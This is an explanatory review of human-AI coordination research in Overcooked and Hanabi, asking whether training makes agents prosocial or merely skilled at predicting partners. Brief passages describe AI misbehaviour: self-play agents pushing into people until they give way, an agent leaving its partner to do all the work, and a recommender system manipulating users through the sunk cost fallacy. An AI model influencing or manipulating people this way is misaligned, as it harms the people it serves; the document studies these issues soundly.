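# Does training alongside humans make AI agents prosocial, or only better coordinators?

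## What is the question, and which games is it asked about?

Human-AI coordination is the branch of machine learning that trains AI agents to work with people on shared tasks. Most of the work uses cooperative games, especially the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, because games have scores and a computer can run thousands of copies at once. Agents have become good at these games, even with partners they have never met. It is less clear whether the training gives agents some regard for the people they play with, or only skill at predicting and steering a partner.

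In an Overcooked kitchen divided by a counter, a person works on the side with the pots and an agent works on the side with the plates. When the soup is nearly done, the agent puts a plate on the counter just as the person turns to get one. An observer might well call that considerate, but it is also the move that earns the most points, because soup can't be served without a plate and both players score when it is served.

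*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version of the game, which simplifies a commercial video game. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while they cook, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Every delivery gives all players 20 points, and the team tries to make as many deliveries as it can before time runs out. A player can step in four directions, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it.

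Agents learn to play by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a description of the game and picks an action, and it occasionally receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities for each action. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The link between action and reward is unusually direct for the plate, because Carroll and colleagues gave their agents a little extra reward early in training for picking one up while soup was cooking. They gradually reduced this bonus to zero as training went on.

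Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write the expected score of a pair of players as

$$S(\pi_c,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t,a^c_t,a^p_t)\right]$$

Here π_c is the agent's policy and π_p the partner's, s_t is the state of the game at step t, the two a's are the players' actions, H is the length of the game, and 𝔼 averages over chance. Both players share one reward function, R. The partner enters the formula through its actions, and the agent does well by choosing actions that fit them. The simplest partner is a copy of the agent, so π_p equals π_c. Researchers call this self-play.

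Some agents explicitly fit their actions to their partner's. The Overcooked agent in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) predicts what its partner will do next. If a soup is ready and the agent predicts that the person will deliver it, the agent leaves the soup and starts on onions for the next pot. With real people, this agent earned a higher mean reward on all five kitchen layouts than both a version without prediction and a version that did not tie its actions to the prediction. An agent can therefore act like a thoughtful partner by predicting what the person will do and pursuing a score.

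### Two hypotheses and the ground between them

The disposition hypothesis is that cooperative training gives an agent a prosocial disposition, which is a tendency to give weight to others' interests for their own sake, even when the agent loses something by doing so. Under this hypothesis, the tendency also generalises to human interests in situations the training never covered.

According to the skill hypothesis, training alongside humans gives an agent a better partner model (an internal representation of what the partner can do, wants or will do next) and the ability to act on it. This skill would be neutral, because an agent could use it to help people or to manipulate them.

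Both hypotheses predict good teamwork when the players make soup together, and an agent could become both more prosocial and better at coordinating. The predictions differ when the players' interests diverge. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, describe this difference for an AI agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. An agent that cooperates out of concern for its group should continue even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while one that cooperates because the copy shares its goals should stop once those goals diverge. The same test applies to an agent and a person.

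Several positions lie in between, and most of the interesting disagreement is probably there. The outcome may depend on the reward, since an agent that earns points only for its own deliveries learns different things than one that earns points for its partner's. It may depend on the partners, since an agent can learn things from a partner who retaliates that it can't learn from one who always gives way. Or the games may matter less than what the model had learnt before it played them, which is a real possibility for language models.

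*You Only Align Once* (2026) offers some evidence for both the disposition hypothesis and the prior-learning view. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-14B, on a cooperation exercise called the Red-Black Game. They then placed it, with no further training, in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. Two populations of 100 agents, one fine-tuned and one unmodified, received the same prompt telling them to exploit others. Trades succeeded 91.5% of the time among the fine-tuned agents and 21.6% among the unmodified ones, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had instilled a disposition. They also found that a model from another family cooperated 62–70% of the time with no specially trained agents in the group, compared with 24.8% for Qwen. They attributed the difference to earlier training that they could neither control nor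 observe.

The transfer is real, but calling it a "disposition" goes further than the evidence. The partners were other language models, so the result applies to human interests only by extension. A trained habit of agreeing to trades would also raise the success rate. Perrault and Wilder warn that changing how a task is framed can dramatically alter how current models behave in this area.

### Capability and disposition

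The two hypotheses rest on a distinction between cooperative capabilities, what a system can do, and cooperative propensities, or "dispositions", what it tends to do. The distinction comes from *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for proposals by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field. In the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli illustrates it by separating the ability to deceive from the tendency to do so. In the kitchen, working out which pot the partner is heading for is a capability. Letting the partner through a narrow gap when the agent loses points of its own by doing so would be evidence of a disposition.

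Tilli lists altruism among the motives worth measuring in an agent, and puts theory of mind under a separate heading. Theory of mind is the ability to model what others want and how they will respond. An agent could score high on altruism and low on theory of mind, or the reverse.

A prosocial agent can give real weight to a partner's interests and still refuse to let the partner take advantage of it. The foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism because an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, and few people would deploy it.

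The disposition hypothesis claims more than the field's founding agenda does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It takes the agents' basic preferences as given, and leaves the work of making a machine's preferences what a human intends mostly to alignment research. The claim that cooperative training will also give machines the intended preferences therefore needs its own evidence.

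### Shared and conflicting interests

Overcooked is a common-payoff game. All players receive the same score, so no move can raise the partner's score while lowering the agent's. In a mixed-motive game, the players' payoffs partly agree and partly conflict.

In a social dilemma, individually tempting choices leave everyone worse off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. Each player scores half a point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would have got by both cooperating.

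A player who passes up the half point may care about the other player, or may just expect to meet them again. When the game repeats with no known end, even a wholly self-interested player can do better by cooperating as long as the other does, which is called reciprocity. Mixed-motive games therefore make it possible to observe a prosocial disposition, but it can be hard to distinguish from reciprocity.

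Hanabi, like Overcooked, is a common-payoff game, but its difficulty comes from limited information rather than movement. Two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. The 50 cards come in five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank and uses one of eight shared information tokens; discarding a card recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card that does not fit. It scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, or nothing if it loses all its lives.

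Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore infer what a teammate means by a hint. If a teammate's hint points out a single red card early on, the card is probably playable, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention it.

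Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Cem, two seats along, that he holds a 2. Cem concludes that it is the white 2, which would fit, but it is the red 2, and the red stack is still empty. Ben, who plays between them, can see Cem's card and the mistake he is about to make. Ben reasons that Ann would give such an odd hint only if he himself held the red 1, so he plays it. Cem's red 2 then fits, and the two cards have been played for a single hint token.

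### Influence and manipulation

Influence is any effect an agent's behaviour has on what its partner does or intends. Carroll and colleagues saw a rather crude, open form of it in one ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, where agents trained through self-play kept colliding with people coming from the opposite direction until the people gave way.

Manipulation is influencing a person by deceit, concealment or exploiting their weaknesses, toward ends they have not accepted. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a recommender system rewarded for keeping people watching. Even if no designer intended it, the system could draw users into a long video series and keep them there through the sunk cost fallacy, the pull to continue because they have already put in the time. They find no consensus definition of manipulation and organise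 the competing ones around four questions: whether the system's training rewards the influence, whether the system plans it, whether the person is unaware of it, and whether it does harm.

The finesse is hard to classify with any simple test. Ann deliberately gives Cem a false belief, but Cem wants the highest team score, the belief helps achieve it, and he will probably be delighted when he finds out. By the definition above, Ann has influenced him without manipulating him. But her ability to work out what someone will wrongly conclude from a true statement would be just as useful to her in a game where Cem stood to lose. Dafoe and colleagues make the general point that understanding others helps with coercion as well as cooperation.

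### Who the training partner is

"Training alongside humans" can mean three things, depending on who supplies the partner's moves, the π_p of the formula.

Few studies train agents alongside humans in the literal sense, where the agent learns while playing with a live person. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), ten participants each trained an agent over 80 trials of a game in which a person and a robot together steer a ball past a barrier to a goal. Each participant started with the same roughly pre-trained agent, because training from scratch takes more of a person's time. In an earlier experiment, *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), a human-robot pair needed only minutes of training to solve a task that neither could do alone. The person was also improving during those minutes, so it is hard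 to tell how much of the progress came from the agent.

More often the partner is a model of people. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of humans for each kitchen and used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions. One clone was the agent's training partner. A second clone, built from separate recordings, was the human proxy, standing in for a person during testing. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made them take a random step when this happened. The clones also didn't adapt to the agent as real players do, so an agent trained with one could not learn to make use of a partner who adapts. A clone of this kind reproduces where people walked and what they picked up, but the data doesn't include whether they enjoyed the game.

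The third arrangement uses no human data in training. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) regarded collecting such data as onerous and expensive. They instead trained their agent with a varied population of artificial partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of each, and hoped that a person's behavior would fall within the range the agent had encountered. Other researchers try to make the artificial partners more human. The partners in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) have limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology, though the resulting agents have not yet been tested with people.

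The last two arrangements are the most common. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with a partner the agent never met in training, without practising together first. Almost all of these papers concentrate on covering the range of possible partners. Zhang and colleagues trained their own agent with a fixed pool of artificial partners across many computer-generated kitchens. After training ended, they recruited 73 people to play with it in games of 200 timesteps each.

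## How do agents learn to work with people in Overcooked?

By 2019, agents trained through self-play, without humans, had done well against human experts at Go and the video game Dota. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not extend to cooperation, where a human partner's mistakes can hurt the agent. In a competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply, so the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In their example, the agent chooses a branch where it expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a common-payoff game, where both players get the same score, the agent chooses the branch that leads to 8 points if both play well. If the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest score available.

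People also do sensible things that a self-play agent has never seen. Two copies of an agent can settle on any arrangement that works, and then they have no reason to try another. In a kitchen with two pots, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents learnt to use only the top one, but people used both. The agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

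### Training with a copied human

Carroll and colleagues addressed this by training the agent with a behaviour clone, the model of recorded human play described above, instead of a copy of itself. The agent treats the clone's moves as part of the kitchen, like the cooking time, and learns which of its own actions get the most soup delivered. The reward is the same shared score as in self-play.

In most kitchens, training the agent with the clone from the start failed. The agent never became a good player and left the clone to earn the points alone. Because the score was shared, the agent was rewarded even for soup it had no part in making. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone.

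The first test paired the agents with the human proxy in games of 400 timesteps. Self-play agents scored far less with the proxy than with copies of themselves. The agent trained with the clone did much better with the proxy, though it usually scored lower than an agent trained with the proxy itself.

Then they had 60 people play all five kitchens, each with one type of agent as a partner. They compared the clone-trained agent with one trained through self-play and one from a population of three agents that trained with one another. The clone-trained agent earned a higher mean reward than both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its lead was smaller than in simulation. The researchers discarded 41 games that were incomplete or in which people seemed more interested in testing the agent than in cooking. With those games included, the lead over self-play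 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap shrank because real people adapt. For example, participants worked out that a self-play agent carrying soup would always take the same path, and they kept out of its way. A good team score can therefore mean that the human adapted to the agent.

The clone may have helped by teaching the agent something about people, or it may just have moved more erratically than a trained partner and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

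### Many artificial partners

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, provides that range by varying the partners. The researchers trained 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents would develop different habits. For example, when two players meet in a corridor, one pair might learn to pass on the left and another on the right. They also saved each agent at three stages: untrained, at half its final score, and fully trained. This gave them 96 partners, ranging from unskilled to expert.

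They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game. Because the frozen partners couldn't adjust, the new agent had to do all the adjusting. The reward was again the shared score for soups, plus 1 point for each tomato placed in a pot, since this version of the game uses tomatoes.

The unskilled partners were essential. When paired with a human proxy, the agent's team made 10.6 deliveries per game if the agent had trained with both skilled and unskilled partners, but only 4.7 if it had trained with fully trained partners alone. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Adding more partners helped less. Training with four self-play agents and their earlier versions led to 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, and increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 raised deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8.

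114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents and earned 10 cents for every dish served. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup on average, significantly more than teams with a clone-trained agent. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also spent more of its time moving, probably because it got stuck less often, and it divided its cooking between the two pots about as evenly as people did. It learnt without any human data, which suggests that much of the benefit of a human model comes from variety.

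### Generated partners

Even 96 partners are a fixed list, and a person's style of play may fall between theirs. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, a method that replaces the list with a generative model. This neural network produces new partners resembling those in its training data.

The model has two parts. An encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers, written z, which capture something of a player's style and skill. A decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts that player's next action. Once the researchers have trained both parts, they can draw a new z at random and let the decoder play as a partner with that style. The agent's objective is the average score over all such partners:

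$$J(\pi_c)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\left[S(\pi_c,\mu_z)\right]$$

Here μ_z is the partner the decoder produces from z, p(z) is the distribution z is drawn from, and S is again the expected shared score.

The recordings can come from artificial partners, people or both. Liang and colleagues tried three artificial pools. The first followed Fictitious Co-Play. The second used Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) training, which favours varied behaviour across the pool. The third used CoMeDi, which favours partners who score badly with one another, so that they adopt different conventions. To combine artificial and human recordings, the researchers started from the MEP pool, adjusted the model using a small set of human recordings, and drew values of z near the average for those recordings.

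They then had 80 people play one-minute games with nine agents in two kitchens. Counter Circuit is a loop around a central counter. Multi-strategy Counter, a new variant, lets players make onion or tomato soup, and one wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives the agents' mean scores with people, first for those that trained directly with each kind of partner and then for those that trained with generated partners.

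| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP pool and human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

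Generated partners led to higher scores in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although the gain for the MEP pool in Counter Circuit could easily be chance. The combined version scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but in their table its leads over the best earlier method in each kitchen are about 20% and 9%, and the 9% lead is not statistically significant.

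A partner generator can't produce behaviour that is missing from its training data. The agents in the CoMeDi pool never learnt to use tomatoes, and neither did the agent that trained with partners generated from that pool.

In the table, the agent trained with a human clone also scored roughly twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in both kitchens, which reverses Strouse and colleagues' main result. Liang and colleagues built their pool from 8 self-play agents, while Strouse and colleagues used 32. Pool size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the earlier tests with a human proxy, a pool of 8 still led to 9.1 deliveries, against 10.6 for a pool of 32. The two teams also used different kitchens, networks and learning algorithms, so rankings from any one laboratory should probably be treated with caution.

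### Partners chosen to be difficult

If partners are chosen at random, the agent spends much of its training with ones it already plays well with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, a method that adds a second learner, the adversary, to pick values of z that expose the agent's weaknesses.

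It is tricky to decide what to reward the adversary for. If it earns more when the team scores less, it finds partners that are no use to anyone. In one test it settled on a partner that stood still in a corner. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore rewarded it for regret, the difference between what a partner scores with its own copy and what it scores with the agent:

$$\text{Regret}=S(\pi_p,\pi_p)-S(\pi_p,\pi_c)$$

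A partner that stands in a corner also scores nothing with its own copy, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Regret is high only for partners that are capable of good teamwork but don't achieve it with this agent. The researchers also froze the generative model, so the adversary could choose partners but not train them to sabotage the game.

The agent trains to reduce this regret. For a given partner, the first term does not depend on the agent, so the agent can reduce regret only by raising the second term, which is still the shared score for delivering soup.

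Forty people each played six rounds, one with each of six agents, in the kitchens that Liang and colleagues had used. On Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% more than the strongest alternative, a GAMMA agent based on the MEP pool. On Counter Circuit the two did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the highest possible score. Chaudhary and colleagues did not include the GAMMA version that used human recordings. But in the earlier study, that version scored only about 5% more than the MEP-based one on Multi-strategy Counter, so GOAT would probably have beaten it there too.

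### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if a single agent had to cope with arbitrary kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, first in a much simpler game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. Agents trained in self-play on one fixed grid adopt a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the reverse in another training run. If the starting positions and green squares change every game, no such rule works for long, so the agent has to respond to where its partner is going. An agent trained this way scored 0.931 on a grid and with partners it had not encountered in training, compared with 0.955 for a perfect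 responder.

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable Overcooked kitchens. They trained the agent on kitchens from this program for 3 billion steps, always pairing it with a copy of itself and rewarding it for the shared score.

The researchers then recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for a ring-shaped kitchen called Coordination Ring. The agent had trained in neither kitchen, yet it scored significantly higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained in the kitchen used for the test. It scored lower than an agent trained in the test kitchens with E3T, a self-play method that adds random moves to the partner's play and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do. Across 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar artificial partners, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero, far below the agent that had trained in neither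 test kitchen.

Jha and colleagues' agent collided with people less often than any other agent in the study. The researchers noticed that it got out of people's way even when this probably lowered the score. This looks more like consideration for the partner than any other behaviour in these experiments. But the two players shared the score, so the agent was not giving up anything of its own for the person's benefit. Jha and colleagues explain the behaviour as a general norm of avoiding collisions, which raised scores across many training kitchens. An agent could well keep such a habit in the occasional kitchen where it doesn't raise the score.

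### When the person takes an unexpected route

The effect of varied training is easiest to see in the Counter Circuit kitchen, where players can carry onions around a loop in either direction or pass them across the central counter. Jha and colleagues mapped their agents' movements and found that one self-play agent had settled on going clockwise, while another, from a separate training run, went counterclockwise. The two agents struggled to play together.

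If the clockwise agent is paired with a person who picks up an onion and sets off counterclockwise, they meet head-on. In training, the agent's copy always moved in the same direction as the agent, so the next square was normally free and the agent learned to step forward with high probability. Now the person blocks that step. Little in the kitchen has changed after the failed attempt, so the agent will most likely try again. The standoff can last until the person backs away, as people did in Carroll and colleagues' ring-shaped kitchen. If the person instead forces the agent off its route, the agent is likely to choose poorly because it rarely visited those places in training.

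The agent trained across many kitchens spread its visits more evenly around the loop. It spent most of its time near both pots, the onions, the plates and the serving area, whereas the self-play agents seemed to use at most one pot. It could also play with both the clockwise and the counterclockwise agent. When the person comes towards it, it can turn back and take its onion to the other pot, or leave the onions to the person and fetch a plate. Jha and colleagues infer this flexibility from the maps and from the scores with other agents.

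Even with varied training, an agent learns to give way only where doing so has led to more soup. The clone-trained agent in Carroll and colleagues' study tended to follow the person's choice of route when it was carrying onions. But when it was carrying a plate to collect a finished soup, it kept to the shorter path even if someone was in the way. Training with the clone may have encouraged this, because the clone took a random step whenever it had been stuck for three timesteps, which would often have cleared the path.

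### Varying both

Combining many partners with many kitchens in training did not work at first. When Jha and colleagues trained an E3T agent across generated kitchens, it scored 28 with unfamiliar artificial partners on the five standard layouts, compared with 131 for their main agent. They thought the combination of unpredictable partners and changing kitchens made the task too noisy for their network size and training length.

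Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work in 2026. They first trained a set of self-play agents across generated kitchens, and saved early, middle and late versions of each as Strouse and colleagues had done. Six of these agents, in three versions each, made up the frozen pool. They then trained a new agent with partners from the pool, again across many kitchens, and gave it an additional task, which was to predict the next state of the game. The complete objective is

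$$J(\pi_c)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M},\,\pi_p\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[S(\pi_c,\pi_p;m)\right]-\lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

where m is a kitchen drawn from the set 𝓜, π_p is a partner drawn from the pool 𝒫, and L_pred is a penalty for wrong predictions, weighted by λ. What happens next depends partly on the partner's move, so an agent can't predict well without information about its partner. When the researchers removed the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar agents fell clearly.

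In their human study, each of the 73 participants played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit and had one game with each of six agents, in random order. The new agent earned a significantly higher mean score than the other five: Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, Jha and colleagues' method, and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. The new agent and Jha and colleagues' agent had not trained in the test kitchens, but the other four had.

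This is the current best result for playing with people in kitchens the agent has never seen. It is less clearly the best overall, because Zhang and colleagues did not test E3T, GAMMA or GOAT. In 2025, E3T outscored Jha and colleagues' agent when playing with people in these same two kitchens. GOAT's largest lead was on Multi-strategy Counter, a kitchen Zhang and colleagues did not use.

They also looked at what the agent had learnt about its partners. A simple classifier could use the network's internal activity to identify whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported.

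The agent uses this information to choose where to put an onion. Suppose the nearest pot contains one onion and another pot contains two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot, which then needs one more onion that the partner will probably bring. With an unskilled partner, it is more likely to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself. The agent does this because it leads to more soup given what the partner is likely to do, whereas a person who did the same might be making allowances for a beginner.

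### What the training rewards

From 2019 to 2026, researchers changed the training partner many times but hardly changed the agent's reward. It is the shared score for soups delivered, sometimes with small bonuses for intermediate steps such as potting a tomato or picking up a dish. GOAT changes the reward for its adversary but not for the agent that later plays with people. Zhang and colleagues' prediction penalty concerns what the partner will do and doesn't depend on whether the partner is enjoying the game.

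None of these rewards has a term for the person's effort, enjoyment or wishes. A game with six deliveries earns 120 points whether the person spent it walking around the agent or working comfortably at a pot. Researchers in several of the studies asked participants how they liked the agents, but only after training was over, so the answers could not affect what the agents learnt. The agents therefore became better at adapting, in that they deliver more soup with a wider range of partners and in a wider range of kitchens. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that nothing in Fictitious Co-Play guarantees that the agent's behaviour fits its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare, and suggested using data on human preferences to adjust agents before release.

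## What do Hanabi and ad hoc teamwork add?

In Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen, so they can coordinate without communicating. Hanabi players can't see their own cards and depend on what their teammates choose to tell them. Hanabi therefore tests communication and raises the question of whether an agent that communicates truthfully is honest.

### One hint, read two ways

Suppose Ann and Ben are playing as a pair. The red stack holds only the 1, and Ben can see a red 3 in Ann's hand. Ann points to one of Ben's five cards and tells him it is red.

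Ben can work out the literal meaning by counting. The deck has ten red cards: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. He can see a 1 and a 3, so his card is one of the other eight. Only the two red 2s would fit on the stack. On this reading, playing the card has a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of losing the team a life, so he should not play it.

If Ann and Ben have agreed that a colour hint on a single card means "play this", Ben plays his red 2 at once without needing to know its rank. But another pair might have agreed that the same hint means "keep this". If Ann is following that convention, she could be pointing at the red 5, which has no second copy. If Ben plays it by mistake, the team loses a life and can no longer finish the red stack.

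In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) did Ben's calculation for 9,017 plays in 425 games between people on hanab.live, an online Hanabi site. Based on the literal content of the hints alone, 31.4% of the plays should have failed, but only 5.3% did. For cards that exactly one hint had pointed to, like Ben's, the figures were 41.1% and 5.5%. The players evidently learnt a lot from their partner's choice of hint. The site's community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely on them less.

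Fukushima and colleagues also analysed older games between people and three hand-written agents. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, and people's plays with them failed 14.4% and 17.6% of the time. The third gave informative hints regardless of what the person would do next, and people's plays with it failed 34.4% of the time.

### Private conventions and Other-Play

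Self-play agents settle on private codes in Hanabi, just as they settle on fixed routes in Overcooked. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) paired agents that had learnt Hanabi in separate training runs of the same method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to get its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as a request to play its second card.

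Other-Play discourages codes that depend on arbitrary labels. Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and earn a point if they pick the same one. The levers look alike, so the strangers succeed one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, agents trained in self-play choose one of the nine worth a full point, because a copy will choose the same one. But two strangers who do this match only one time in nine. The strangers would do much better if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

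The training objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[S(\pi,\phi(\pi))\right]$$

where S is again the expected shared score, Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ(π) is the same policy playing under one of them. In Hanabi the relabellings swap the colours. If the agent's red may be its partner's blue, a rule such as "red means discard your first card" stops working, and training removes it.

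Other-Play raised the score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which the agent predicted whether its own cards were playable raised the score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points that teams had earned before losing all their lives.

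Some private codes still work after the colours are relabelled. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, went further and trained an agent that draws no inferences from its partner's choices. They first tried the method on a small game in which Ann sees a cat or a dog that a barrier hides from Ben. Ann can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier, or end the game for 1 point. Ben can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or decline for half a point.

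Self-play agents use the light as a signal, but some training runs settle on "on means cat" and others on "on means dog". When agents from different runs play together, they therefore score +10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Partners that have not trained together would do better to remove the barrier, which guarantees 5 points.

Off-Belief Learning finds this solution by treating the past and the future differently. The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but expects all players to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. The value of a position is

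$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

Here τⁱ is everything player i has observed, and B gives the probability of each full history τ that fits those observations, assuming everyone has followed π₀ so far. V^π₁ is the expected score from τ onward under π₁.

At level 1, π₀ picks actions at random. A random Ann is as likely to switch on the light for a cat as for a dog, so Ben learns nothing from the light and declines to guess. Ann expects this and removes the barrier. She also has to expect Ben to guess sensibly once he sees the animal. If she thought his future moves were random too, she would take her 1 point and leave.

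In the Hanabi example, a level 1 agent in Ben's place would take the hint literally and leave the red card alone until it learnt the rank. A level 1 agent in Ann's place would account for this by supplying the rank. Level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points when paired with themselves and 20.85 when paired with separately trained level 1 agents.

Level 2 uses the level 1 agent as π₀, so it assumes that past hints came from a player who shares useful facts, and draws conclusions from that. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and level 4 on level 3. Level 4 scored 24.10 with itself and 23.76 with separately trained agents. When Fukushima and colleagues ran the published agents, the cards that level 1 played had a literal failure probability of 7.8%, compared with 22.3% for level 4. But the observed failure rate was 6.3% for level 1's plays and 2.5% for level 4's.

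Strong coordination therefore doesn't require a rich model of a partner's intentions. The level 1 agent doesn't model why its partner acts, and it still earns 21 of 25 points. The higher-level agents do make inferences, but these are about which cards would have led a sensible player to give a particular hint. Agents at all levels assume that the partner wants a high score.

This is a reason not to treat a high score as a sign that an agent understands its partner, let alone cares about it. It is also a problem for the skill hypothesis, since an agent can coordinate well without learning the kind of partner model that manipulation would need. Playing well with human-like partners does require more, however. With a clone of human players, level 1 averaged only 13.56 points, compared with 16.76 for level 4.

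### Human-regularised play and the 2025 challenge

Another approach is to learn the conventions people already use. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, started from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. The players all followed the H-group conventions, a set of strategies written down by the site's community. Agents trained only by behaviour cloning were fragile. The two-player clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11% and 18% of games with themselves, and the three-player clones did so in most games.

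The researchers therefore continued training the clones in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play:

$$L=(1-\lambda)L_{\text{play}}+\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Training minimizes L. L_play falls as the agent's play improves, D_KL measures how far its action probabilities are from the clone's, and λ sets the balance between the two. The resulting two-player agents almost never scored zero. They still predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones did.

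These agents are the challenge's human proxies. Entrants play 1,000 games with them through a server and never receive the agents themselves. Entrants may train on only 3,079 of the human games, because the organisers want methods that work with little data. The table gives the mean scores of the organisers' own baselines.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | – |
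| Trained with a clone of the open games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Human-regularised, open games only | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
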